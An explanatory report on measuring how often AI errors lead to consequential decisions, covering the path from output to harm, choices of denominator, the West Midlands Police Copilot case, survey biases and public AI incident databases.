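# Measuring How Often AI Errors Lead to Consequential Decisions

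## What would have to be counted?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft letters, summarise case files, look up facts, screen job applicants and suggest diagnoses, and some of their output is wrong. Most of these errors have no further effect, because the user spots the mistake or never needed the answer. A few become the basis for a medical treatment, a court ruling or a public body's restrictions on what people may do. No public body keeps a general count of such decisions, and anyone who tries to make one must first decide what to include.

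An AI error is an output that is false, fabricated or unsuitable for the use someone makes of it, judged against a stated standard. For example, a summary of a patient's file that leaves out an allergy may contain no false sentence but still be unsuitable for someone writing a prescription. A consequential decision is a choice or action with a material effect on someone's health, money, liberty, rights, work or safety. It is based on an AI error if a correct output would have changed the decision or removed its stated reason. Harm is a separate event that may follow the decision. A bank can refuse a loan because of a debt that an AI system invented, then reverse the refusal the next morning before the applicant has lost anything.

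### Five steps from output to harm

An AI error harms someone in five steps: someone uses an AI system, the output is wrong, nobody notices, someone acts on it, and harm follows. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, makes a roughly similar division between the "supply" of AI falsehoods (how systems come to generate them) and the "demand" (how people interpret them and react). The two parts need different evidence, because testing a model can show how often it is wrong but not how often people miss its mistakes.

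Suppose that the staff of some organisation put 10,000 questions to an AI system in a month, with these invented results:

| Stage reached | Number | Share of all answers | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 10,000 | 100% | – |
| Wrong | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong and unnoticed | 100 | 1% | 20% |
| Acted on | 20 | 0.2% | 20% |
| Harmful | 2 | 0.02% | 10% |

"The error rate" could correctly refer to 5%, 1%, 0.2% or 0.02%, although the largest of these figures is 250 times the smallest. Benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to test their models, produce figures like the 5%. Figures from a hospital's or an insurer's records of damage would be closer to the 0.02%.

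The right-hand column shows why the first figure does not reliably predict the others. If a better model halves the wrong answers to 250, but the staff trust it more and let 40% of them pass instead of 20%, a hundred errors still go unnoticed. If people otherwise behave as before, the number of bad decisions stays the same. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

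Real cases don't always fit the table neatly. One wrong figure in a template can affect hundreds of decisions, so more people may act on errors than there are errors. Acting on an output includes deciding not to do something, as when a doctor doesn't order a test because a risk score is low. The person who acts may also not be the one who runs the system. In a case Shao cites, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, and the customer relied on the answer. Even the first step can go unnoticed. In a survey Shao cites, 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% recognised that they had.

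The 400 errors that the staff did catch are near misses, which means someone stopped them before anyone acted on them or came to harm. A record of damage omits them. They are also the only direct evidence of how well the checking works, so without counting them, researchers cannot distinguish an organisation that checks carefully from one that has been lucky.

### Events, opportunities and people

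Every rate has a numerator, the number of events, and a denominator, the number of occasions on which one could have happened. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) shows what goes wrong when the denominator is missing. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, detection may have improved, or organisations may be using twice as much AI. These explanations call for quite different policies, and the count alone is not enough to tell which apply.

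The numerator is also hard to count, because it is unclear what counts as one event. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which draws on experience running a public catalogue of AI failures, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can enter this as one incident or as one for each family, and it is unclear when the incident started or when the harm ended. The paper also notes that a popular chatbot has millions of users, so even a small probability of fabrication can affect thousands of people. At the invented rate of 0.02%, ten million answers would lead to 2,000 harmful decisions, which a catalogue might record as a single entry.

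Denominators are easy to find in some fields. For self-driving cars, regulators can observe the miles driven and calculate crashes per million miles. In recruitment, Santoro finds that an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software that tracks applicants, but that nobody knows the denominator, which is the number of individual hiring decisions AI shapes.

Health care offers a choice of denominators, and Santoro sets out three:

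- *Each model output.* This covers every prediction, score or flag that a system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds, most of them in the background, and current records do not allow anyone to trace which of them contributed to a patient's outcome.
- *Each AI-assisted decision.* This covers every documented occasion on which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these if electronic health records flagged them; most do not.
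- *Each patient encounter.* This covers every visit or stay in which an AI system is active in any capacity. It is the easiest to approximate from existing data and the bluntest, because an encounter in which AI did something trivial counts the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis.

If the invented numbers came from a hospital, the 10,000 outputs might arise in 500 patient encounters, with clinicians responding to 2,000 of the outputs and two patients coming to harm. The rate of harm would then be 0.02% per output, 0.1% per AI-assisted decision and 0.4% per encounter. A software vendor could quote the lowest rate and a patients' group the highest, even though both rates count the same two patients.

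The AI-assisted decision seems the natural unit to count when measuring how often errors lead to decisions, because each one is a point where someone could have gone wrong by following the system. But this count omits cases where a system should have raised an alarm and didn't. Those cases involve no recommendation and no response to one, so they are missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

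The denominator can also be people or organisations, in which case time matters too. Incidence is the number of new events in a period divided by the opportunities for them. Prevalence is the share of people, documents or organisations affected, either at one point in time or at any time so far. If the 10,000 answers went to 200 employees, and 15 of them accounted for the 20 times someone acted on an error, the incidence that month is 20 per 10,000 answers, or 0.2%. The prevalence among employees is 15 in 200, or 7.5%. If the 15 are a new random selection each month, about 61% of employees will have acted on an AI error at least once by the end of a year, while the incidence stays at 0.2%. Headlines saying that most workers have acted on an AI error and that such errors are rare could therefore both be accurate.

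### The match that never took place

Santoro notes that the rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision cannot show whether AI caused them; that takes a controlled comparison with unassisted care. The comparison supplies the baseline, which is the rate of bad decisions that would have occurred without AI. In the example, 20 decisions rest on AI errors, but the staff would also have acted on some wrong information if they had looked everything up by hand. If they would have done so 15 times, AI added five bad decisions, whereas if they would have done so 30 times, AI reduced the total by ten. Attribution is the corresponding judgement about a single case, that an AI error and not something else caused the decision or harm.

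A British case shows how hard that judgement can be even with good records and official inquiries. On 16 October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a panel convened by the city council to advise on event safety, advised Aston Villa football club to give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this, and the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that the police's input was the main driver of the decision. In a written report for the panel's next meeting, on 24 October, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the head of the police inspectorate, reported that someone in the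 force had traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The force took a long time to find this out. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the claim came from "social media scraping". In January he told them that the force did not use AI and that a Google search was to blame, and six days later he wrote to correct himself. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the force said that the Copilot search took place on 5 September and that the result was emailed the same day to the silver commander, a senior officer planning the operation. The police therefore had the false fixture for seven weeks before it appeared in the report. Cooke's inspectors gathered some 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews, and few errors in routine paperwork will attract that much attention.

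The decision would probably have been the same without the invented match. Cooke, who reviewed recordings of the panel's meetings, found that in their oral briefing on 16 October, when the panel settled on the ban, the police did not mention the further inaccuracies in the later report. The police had other reasons for worry, including expected protests, disorder around a visit by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023, and intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves. The deciding factor was their account of violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford agreed that information from the Dutch police had been the "tipping point". However, Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend, whether or not they voiced them to the panel.

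Copilot's other contributions are harder to dismiss than the fictitious fixture. The MPs saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began as a Copilot query. They found AI-derived material in a letter that a senior officer sent to the panel's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban. The letter described people being thrown into the river and disorder aimed at Muslim communities, but the MPs did not specify which of its claims came from the AI search. According to the Dutch police, the one person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter. Without the false claims, the police advising the panel would have had a milder picture of Amsterdam. Probably no one can now establish whether that would have changed their advice, because nobody recorded the conversation with the Dutch police and the officer who took part threw away his handwritten notes.

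The same police report gives a rough sense of the baseline. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in it and traces one to Copilot, although the MPs' later findings suggest that AI contributed to others. Some were human errors. The police wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption"; the Dutch commanders put the figure at 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, and the MPs concluded that the force had selected evidence to justify the ban. If that is right, the decision contributed to the error, because officers who already leaned towards excluding the fans had little reason to check a search result that suited them.

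Commentators have argued about whether the ban was right, which is a separate question. Hobbs (2026), in *Viewpoint*, thought it harsh but justifiable despite the errors. Dickson and Hirsh (2026), in *The Prohibition of Maccabi Tel Aviv Supporters*, written for a centre that studies antisemitism, argue that the risks as the police assessed them did not justify it. Elliott, in *Police chiefs told ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans at Aston Villa*, reported that police chiefs heard much the same within a week of the ban. Both positions make the AI error matter less, because correct facts would also have supported the ban if Hobbs is right, while on Dickson and Hirsh's view the fault lay in the judgement and the ban was a mistake even given the police's exaggerated assessment.

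Even the number of decisions is unclear. The panel's chair had promised to consider the matter entirely afresh on the basis of the written report of 24 October, and the ban stood. In August 2026, with its inquiry still open, the IOPC, the watchdog that investigates police conduct, wrote that this report "underpinned" the ban. That is hard to reconcile with Cooke's finding that the panel had already decided on 16 October, unless the second meeting counts as a second decision. If it does, the people who made that decision had the false fixture in front of them.

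Public databases reduce all this to a line or two. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary, according to which the police used Copilot to draft the report and the false information led to the ban. Cooke and the MPs made neither claim. They describe a search, and a decision with several causes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1400* is more careful and places the error in "materials used to justify" the exclusion.

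The case belongs in the numerator under one half of the definition, because false material from an AI system was part of the stated ground for the decision, at least in the written case of 24 October. Nobody has shown that it meets the other half, under which the decision would have been different with correct output.

### When the system acts by itself

So far, a person has always stood between the error and the action. An AI agent carries out tasks such as making payments or changing records without asking a person at each step, so the second, third and fourth steps of the path become one. In the invented example, all 500 wrong outputs become wrong actions unless an automatic check or a limit on the agent's permissions stops them. If nothing does, the wrong outputs acted on rise from 0.2% to 5% of all outputs. If one in ten of these did damage, as before, there would be 50 harms instead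 of two, but that proportion came from errors that people had failed to catch and might not hold for the rest.

When someone notices an error after the system has acted on it, the count should include how long the wrong action stood before they found it and whether they could undo it. Paeth and colleagues list Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident of "near harm". The cars had already acted on the error, and only circumstances prevented damage.

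Some of the counting is easier for AI agents, because software can log every action they take. Researchers must still choose whether to measure errors per task or per action, since one task may consist of hundreds of actions. Attribution also remains difficult, because a bad outcome may result as much from how someone chose the agent's task and decided what it could do without asking as from the output that went wrong.

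## What do people say when they are asked?

The easiest way to find out how often people act on AI errors is to ask them. A questionnaire can uncover decisions that never appear in court records or news reports, and researchers can use the same one in dozens of countries. But people can report only the errors they noticed and still remember. Some will not admit that they acted on an error, and others will report things that never happened.

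### Mistakes "due to AI"

The broadest evidence comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped to fund the work. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked how often, at work, people had "made mistakes in your work due to AI". In response, 44% said never, 25% said rarely, and 31% said sometimes, often or very often. Headlines usually quote 56%, which includes everyone who did not answer "never", and nearly half of that group said they rarely made such mistakes.

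The percentages appear to refer to employees who use AI, not to everyone in the survey. About 67% of respondents had a job, and 27% of those never intentionally used AI at work. If the 56% applies to the employees who did use it, about 41% of all employees and 27% of all respondents reported a mistake.

Those shares may not hold for the world as a whole. Each country supplied between 1,001 and 1,098 people, whatever its population. The researchers matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, but half of the respondents had been to university, and graduates in this survey used AI at work more than other people did.

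It is also unclear what people counted as a mistake. Some will have included near misses, and others will have left them out. Gillespie and colleagues think that most of the mistakes came from using incorrect or fabricated output, but that some may have come from misinterpreting the output. If the output was correct and the employee misread it, there was no AI error. A wrong date in an internal email also counts as much as a wrong dose on a prescription, and the question does not mention decisions.

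Employees also reported benefits. In organisations that use AI, 58% said it had increased the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, 32% saw no effect and 10% said it had reduced them. This is compatible with the 56%, because someone can make a few new mistakes with AI and avoid more old ones. But these answers are a weak substitute for a baseline, since people were comparing their present work with their memory of past work.

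About 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and on average only half said they regularly engaged critically with AI at work. The 66% suggests that many errors would go unnoticed by the person who asked for the output, but it is not an error rate, because relying on an unchecked answer does no damage if the answer is right.

The same survey contains hints about how far to trust such answers. While 47% admitted using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, 63% had seen or heard of other people doing so. The gap could arise because some people are embarrassed to admit such use, or because several respondents know about the same colleague's conduct, which the survey then counts several times.

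The results for training are harder to interpret. Among employees with AI training, 63% reported complacent or inappropriate use, a category that includes making mistakes, compared with 46% of those without training. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often people used AI. Yet trained employees were also more likely to say they engaged critically with AI most of the time or always (53% compared with 40%). They may take more risks because they feel confident, or they may recognise more of their own lapses. If the second explanation is right, teaching staff to spot errors would worsen a company's survey results while improving its decisions.

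The result loses some precision when other people retell it. Leodex's news item *KPMG* described the 56% as people who "made costly mistakes" by relying on unverified output. The question did not mention cost, and nobody asked whether the people who made mistakes had failed to check the output.

### Organisations and professions

Surveys of managers cover something closer to harm, but the managers are reporting events that mostly happened to other people. For *The state of AI in 2025*, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in June and July of that year. Of those whose organisations used AI, 51% said their organisation had experienced at least one negative consequence. Nearly a third of all respondents reported a consequence of inaccurate output.

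A manager at a company with 50,000 employees will hear about few of their mistakes. But a company of that size has far more chances to make one, so "at least one instance" partly measures the organisation's size. Two managers from the same firm may also report the same event.

The figures for financial losses are higher still. Appinventiv, a software developer, cites a 2025 survey of 975 top executives by the accounting firm EY, in which 99% said that their organisations had suffered AI-related financial losses and 64% put the losses above $1 million. Such losses can come from fines or abandoned projects as well as from wrong answers. And because almost all the executives said yes, their answers can't be used to tell careful organisations from careless ones.

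Executives often talk about the speed of decisions. In Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, a survey of 3,500 senior leaders, 81% said AI had made decision-making and execution faster. This figure doesn't measure how many of the faster decisions were wrong.

Professionals can describe their own work more closely. PPC Land's *Nearly half of marketers encounter AI errors weekly* covers a survey of 565 digital marketers in the United States by NP Digital, a marketing agency. About 47% said they encountered AI inaccuracies several times a week, and 36.5% said incorrect AI-generated content had already gone public. The second question is better than most because publication is a definite event. But an error in a blog post rarely has a material effect on anyone, and the marketers could count only errors that somebody had found.

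Ordinary users report surprisingly few problems. According to EMARKETER's *One in 3 genAI users encounter inaccuracies or misleading outputs*, Deloitte found in 2025 that 33% of American users of generative AI had experienced inaccurate or misleading output. The other two thirds apparently had not. But if an assistant is wrong in only 1% of its answers, someone who has asked it 200 questions has an 87% chance of having received at least one wrong answer. Some of the two thirds will have asked very few questions, but many must have received errors and believed them.

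| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share | Nearest step on the path from output to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, in EMARKETER | US users of generative AI | Inaccurate or misleading output | 33% | Wrong output, if noticed |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI | A mistake at work due to AI | 56% | Unnoticed at first, perhaps acted on |
| NP Digital, in PPC Land | US digital marketers | Incorrect AI content published | 36.5% | Acted on |
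| McKinsey | People answering for organisations | A negative consequence of inaccuracy | Nearly a third | Acted on, perhaps harmful |
| EY, in Appinventiv | Top executives | An AI-related financial loss | 99% | Harm, though perhaps without an AI error |

The five surveys asked different people different questions, so the shares don't fall from the first row to the last, as they would if every survey had asked the same people about the same events. For the same reason, dividing one row by another wouldn't give a valid estimate of, say, how many errors lead to losses.

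### Where does the 47% come from?

According to one widely repeated figure, 47% of enterprise AI users, meaning people who use AI in companies, have made at least one major business decision based on "hallucinated" content, or content that an AI system made up. The questionnaire, sample and fieldwork dates behind this figure remain untraced. If the figure were reliable, it would provide what all these surveys lack, a direct estimate of how many people have made a consequential decision based on an AI error.

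Spivack's essay *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (24 May 2025) credits the figure to a "Deloitte Global Survey", which its source list titles *Enterprise AI Decision-Making Risks* without giving a link. The essay describes the content behind the decisions as "potentially inaccurate". Appinventiv instead calls the content "hallucinated" and credits the figure to a 2026 dataset from AllAboutAI, a website that publishes AI statistics. Biz4Group's *AI Hallucinations in Enterprise Applications* uses the same wording as Appinventiv but credits "industry research". The text of Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* refers to 47% of enterprise users, but the line under the title refers to 47% of enterprises making decisions based on "fabricated content".

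Each rewording changes the claim. Almost everything an AI system writes is potentially inaccurate, so a careful respondent who has used AI for a major decision should say yes to Spivack's version, even if the output had no errors. To say yes to the "hallucinated" version, respondents must have discovered that the content was false.

The switch from users to enterprises matters even more. Suppose each company has ten AI users who go wrong independently. If 47% of users had made such a decision, 99.8% of companies would have at least one such user. If instead 47% of companies had at least one, only about 6% of users would have made such a decision.

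Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) can't be the source of Spivack's claim, because the more than 3,200 business and IT leaders it draws on answered in August and September 2025, months after Spivack's essay. Two earlier Deloitte surveys are old enough to be the source. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* draws on 2,773 leaders who answered between July and September 2024, and *Leadership, governance, and workforce decision-making about ethical AI* (2024) draws on 100 corporate executives who answered in June of that year. Neither has the title that Spivack gives, and their dates are no evidence that either included the question. If the smaller survey were the source, the claim would rest on 47 executives.

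The websites that repeat the claim seem to draw on the same statistics, so their number does not make it stronger. Spivack and Four Dots both report that AI hallucinations cost companies $14,200 per employee each year, that 91% of company AI policies cover them, and that the market for tools to detect them grew by 318%. Four Dots lists AllAboutAI and a "Deloitte Global AI Survey" among its sources, and Spivack cites AllAboutAI for several of his other figures. The authors probably copied from one compilation or from each other.

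Many of them also have something to sell. Biz4Group advertises its own AI systems in the article that contains the claim, and Spivack's essay ends with a call for automated fact-checking. This helps explain why so few of the people repeating the number looked for the survey, though it doesn't show that the number is false.

A real survey with the same percentage could easily add to the confusion. In 2026 OneStream, a company that sells finance software, reported that 47% of finance and technology executives had made a material decision based on bad financial data. The question was not about AI errors, and bad data can also come from a mistyped cell or an outdated ledger. Although this result too comes from a company that sells a remedy, it is more useful as a hint about the baseline, because it suggests that many executives believe they have made important decisions on wrong information,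 whatever its source.

### Why people give the wrong answer

Survey results can be too high or too low. Most obviously, people cannot report errors they never noticed. A consultant who doesn't check a reference won't know that an AI system invented it. West Midlands Police could not have reported their fictitious match as an AI error before they traced it to Copilot.

People who do know may keep quiet. Admitting to sending a client made-up figures is embarrassing, and in some jobs they could be dismissed for it. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous for this reason and still warn that the results may understate careless use. But someone who made an ordinary mistake while a chatbot was open may prefer to remember it as the chatbot's fault, and the phrase "due to AI" leaves that judgement entirely to the respondent.

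Some respondents answer without paying attention. Many online surveys use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take questionnaires for small rewards, and some members rush through the questions. In 2024, the Pew Research Center reported that when it asked members of an opt-in panel whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. Such respondents would probably also say they had made a major decision based on false AI output.

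A sponsor can get a higher figure from a survey without falsifying anything. For example, a company that sells fact-checking software can choose a broad question, put it to people who already worry about the subject, and publish only the most alarming answers. The remedy is to publish the full questionnaire and the number of people who answered each question, even when the results are dull.

A question that begins "Have you ever" measures prevalence. Researchers can learn little about incidence from the answers unless they also know how often people used AI. Suppose that 56% of people have made at least one mistake, and that each use carries the same small chance of leading to one. That chance is about 4% if each person has used AI 20 times, but about 0.16% if each has used it 500 times. In the Melbourne survey, 17% of employees used AI daily and 15% only a few times a year, so no single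 number of uses fits everyone.

People can mean different things by words such as "rarely". A lawyer who has found two mistakes in a year of daily use may say they happen "rarely", while a colleague who suffered serious consequences from one of them may say "sometimes".

### When most of the yeses are false

When an event is uncommon, people who wrongly say yes distort the result far more than people who wrongly say no. The size of the distortion depends on the question's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a real event who report it, and specificity is the share of people without one who correctly say no.

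Suppose that 1% of 10,000 survey respondents have made a consequential decision based on an AI error, and that the survey has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 100 people with a real case, 50 say yes. Of the other 9,900, 495 (5%) also say yes. The result is 545 reported cases, or 5.45%, which is more than five times the true figure even though half of the real cases go unreported. Only about one in eleven of the people who say yes has a real case.

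In general, if *p* is the true share, the share who say yes is

*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the results for other true rates are as follows:

| True share | Share who say yes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.05% | About 50 times too high |
| 1% | 5.45% | More than 5 times too high |
| 9.1% | 9.1% | None, because the two kinds of error cancel |
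| 20% | 14% | Too low by almost a third |
| 50% | 27.5% | Too low by almost half |

The same questionnaire can thus overstate how often a rare problem occurs and understate how often a common one does. It also barely detects changes in the rate of a rare problem, since a tenfold rise from 0.1% to 1% moves the result by less than half a percentage point.

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can rearrange the formula to calculate the true share from the answers. In the example, they would subtract the 5% false-yes rate from 5.45% and divide the remainder by 0.45, which gives 1%. But small errors in the assumed values can make the result badly wrong. Assuming a specificity of 96% instead of 95% would give 3.2%, and assuming 94% would give a negative number. To find the real values, researchers would have to check some of the respondents' answers against their documents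 or chat histories.

The classic dispute about this concerned guns. For *Armed Resistance to Crime* (1995), the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz interviewed about 5,000 American adults by telephone. Roughly 1.3% said they had used a gun in self-defence during the previous year. Projected onto the adult population, that came to as many as 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year. The government's survey of crime victims pointed to about 100,000 or fewer.

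David Hemenway, a Harvard health policy researcher, explained the gap in *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use* (1997). The estimate rested on about 65 of the 5,000 respondents, who said yes. If the government's figure was right, only two or three should have, so about 60 false answers would account for nearly the whole result. People might answer falsely to look brave, or because they misremembered an older event as having happened in the past year. Hemenway also cited a 1994 poll whose answers, projected in the same way, implied that more than a million Americans had been in contact with aliens.

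He also compared the estimate with outside facts. Kleck and Gertz's respondents reported so many defensive gun uses against burglars that, given the known number of burglaries, gun owners who were home and awake would have had to use their guns more than 100% of the time. A similar check on AI surveys would compare the number of serious mistakes a company's staff report with the number of important decisions they make.

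Kleck and Gertz objected that many people would conceal a defensive gun use, for instance because they had carried the gun illegally. Some probably did. But so few people have a defensive gun use to conceal that concealment would have to be extremely common to offset even a small share of everyone else wrongly answering yes.

Mistakes of any kind that people attribute to AI are evidently common, so a few per cent of false answers would not change the picture that Gillespie and colleagues give. If the question had a sensitivity of only 50%, their 56% would be impossible without many false yeses, because even if every employee had made such a mistake, only half would have said so. False answers are a bigger problem when the question is about consequential mistakes. Mistakes that changed a medical treatment or a legal outcome are rarer than mistakes in general, and those within the last month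 are rarer still. A single yes-or-no question about them could produce a headline figure made up mostly of false answers.

### Better ways to ask

The government survey that Hemenway preferred, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey, has two features worth copying. The first is bounded recall. People tend to think memorable events happened more recently than they did, which psychologists call telescoping, so they report a burglary from last year when asked about the past six months. The survey's interviewers return to the same households every six months and can use the previous interview as a boundary to recognise events already reported. For AI, an interviewer could ask about the past month, return a month later, and ask only about what had happened since.

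The second feature is the order of the questions. Interviewers ask people how they defended themselves only after those people have described a crime, which leaves far fewer people who could give a false yes. A survey about AI could first ask what important decisions someone made in the past month, then which of them involved AI, and then whether any of the AI's output turned out to be wrong. Anyone who said yes would have to describe the output, how they discovered the error and what they would have done with correct information.

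Such a survey would miss some real cases, because people forget details or tire of the questions. Suppose it detected only 40% of them but raised the specificity to 99.9%. If the true rate were 1%, the survey would show about 0.5%, which is half the true rate rather than more than five times it. About 80% of the yes answers would be genuine. The follow-up questions would also show whether a mistake affected someone's money or only a slide in a presentation.

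In a diary study, people note each time they use AI for a decision, say for two weeks, along with any errors they find. This supplies the denominator that the surveys above lack and removes the need to interpret "rarely". But keeping a diary takes effort, so busy people drop out, and those who continue may check AI output more carefully than usual because they have been asked to record its errors. A mistake may also be discovered months after the diary ends. Researchers could later ask how each decision turned out, although people will have forgotten some of them by then.

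Neither method does much about embarrassment. To address it, survey researchers have developed questions that conceal what any one person did but still show what share of the group did it.

In a list experiment, researchers divide people at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and says how many are true without saying which. The second group sees the same four and one more: "I based an important decision on AI output that turned out to be false." If the average is 1.80 in the first group and 1.92 in the second, the difference of 0.12 means that about 12% of people based an important decision on false AI output. A person's answer reveals that they did this only if all five statements are true of them, and researchers choose the harmless ones to make that unlikely.

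A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error on that 12% would be about nine percentage points either way. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 1.4 points. The list experiment would need around 76,000 people to match that, and for an event that affects 1% of people, a list experiment of any ordinary size would be practically useless.

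Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to hide each person's true answer. In one common version, everyone rolls a die in private. Those who roll a one must say no, those who roll a six must say yes, and the rest answer truthfully. Nobody else can tell whether a particular yes was forced or truthful, but the researchers know that about a sixth of all answers are forced yeses and about two thirds are truthful. If 25% say yes, they subtract 16.7 points and divide by two thirds to get an estimate of 12.5%. With 2,000 people, the margin of error is just under three points, which is smaller than a list experiment would give with the same number of people.

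But it depends on people following odd instructions. Some people who roll a six refuse to say yes to something they have not done, and others misunderstand or ignore the rules. Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann tested a related technique in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (2017) by asking about things that are true of almost nobody, such as having received a donated organ. The technique still produced false positives of up to several per cent. Researchers had often judged such methods by whether they yielded more admissions than a direct question, but careless answers also increase the number of admissions.

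For AI errors, the best design depends on why people give wrong answers. Randomised response would help if most of them know about their mistakes and are ashamed. If most have never noticed their mistakes, secrecy would make no difference, and the money would be better spent on checking some of their decisions with them. A survey could test this by putting the direct question to a random half of its sample and the die version to the other half. It could also ask about something impossible, to detect people who are not following the rules. If the estimated share of people making mistakes was about the same in both halves, embarrassment would probably not be the main problem.

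## What do public databases of AI incidents count?

Incident databases depend on what becomes public, usually through the news. They can therefore include mistakes that nobody would admit in a survey, which captures only what respondents notice and are willing to report. Three databases collect AI failures of every kind from around the world: the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the Responsible AI Collaborative; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries; and AIAAIC, short for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies".

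The three databases define their subject differently, and experts had still not agreed on what an AI incident is by July 2025 (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). The table's sizes for AIID and AIM come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and its size for AIAAIC comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026).

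| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Articles and documents that contributors send in | A commercial news feed | Submissions from anyone |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Actual harm ("incident") or plausible future harm ("hazard") | A public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and also controversies |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
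| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | More than 2,000 incidents |

### Editors and algorithms

By spring 2026, AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors send in an article they happened to read, though some run keyword searches. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the five tests that editors then apply. The tests require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, some harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They record allegations without ruling on them, so an entry does not prove that an AI system made an error.

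In AIID, each article is a report, and all the reports about one event belong to one incident. If a court fines someone over the event two years later, the editors add that news to the existing incident.

AIM is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the company Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models examine about 1,000 AI-related groups a day and sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and decides whether to merge them. The published procedure includes no human editor. When a model creates an entry, it also writes the summary from three of the articles. This is probably why the summary of the Maccabi Tel Aviv case goes beyond what the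 official inquiries found.

AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days, and later articles are likely to become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues point out that newspapers often return to an incident months or years later. A single lawsuit can therefore produce several entries in AIM but only one in AIID.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, describe AIAAIC's wider scope. AIAAIC's entries include a dispute about OpenAI using YouTube videos to train a model, which involves no wrong output. Its definition of an incident also requires that the event become public, so a failure that a company keeps hidden does not count.

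All three databases contain many events that are not AI errors. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 296 deepfake incidents in AIID up to September 2025, when the database had about 1,200 incidents. In a typical deepfake scam, the software does what the scammer wants, so about a quarter of the database has little bearing on how often people act on wrong answers.

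### Why the numbers keep rising

AIID held 657 incidents on 5 May 2024, 1,200 on 13 October 2025 and 1,460 in about May 2026. It grew by about 31 incidents a month between the first two dates and about 37 a month between the last two. These counts are based on when editors added the entries, which can be long after the events. For self-driving cars, the average gap between an incident and a report on it was 170 days.

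AIM's growth is harder to interpret because the OECD replaced its older machine-learning techniques with language models in November 2024. It was still reprocessing the earlier entries in September 2025, so a chart that spans the change may show a false jump. The OECD's description also gives two growth rates, around 10 and around 30 entries a day. At 30 a day, the monitor would have added about 16,000 entries between the change and May 2026, more than it contained in total, so the lower figure seems closer.

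Santoro's four explanations for a rising count (more failures, more use, more reporting and better detection) all apply to these databases. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate some of them for one kind of harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users raised the subject. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in AIID, and from 8 to 77 in AIM. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only 3 individual cases remained from AIM's 77 entries, compared with 1 the year before.

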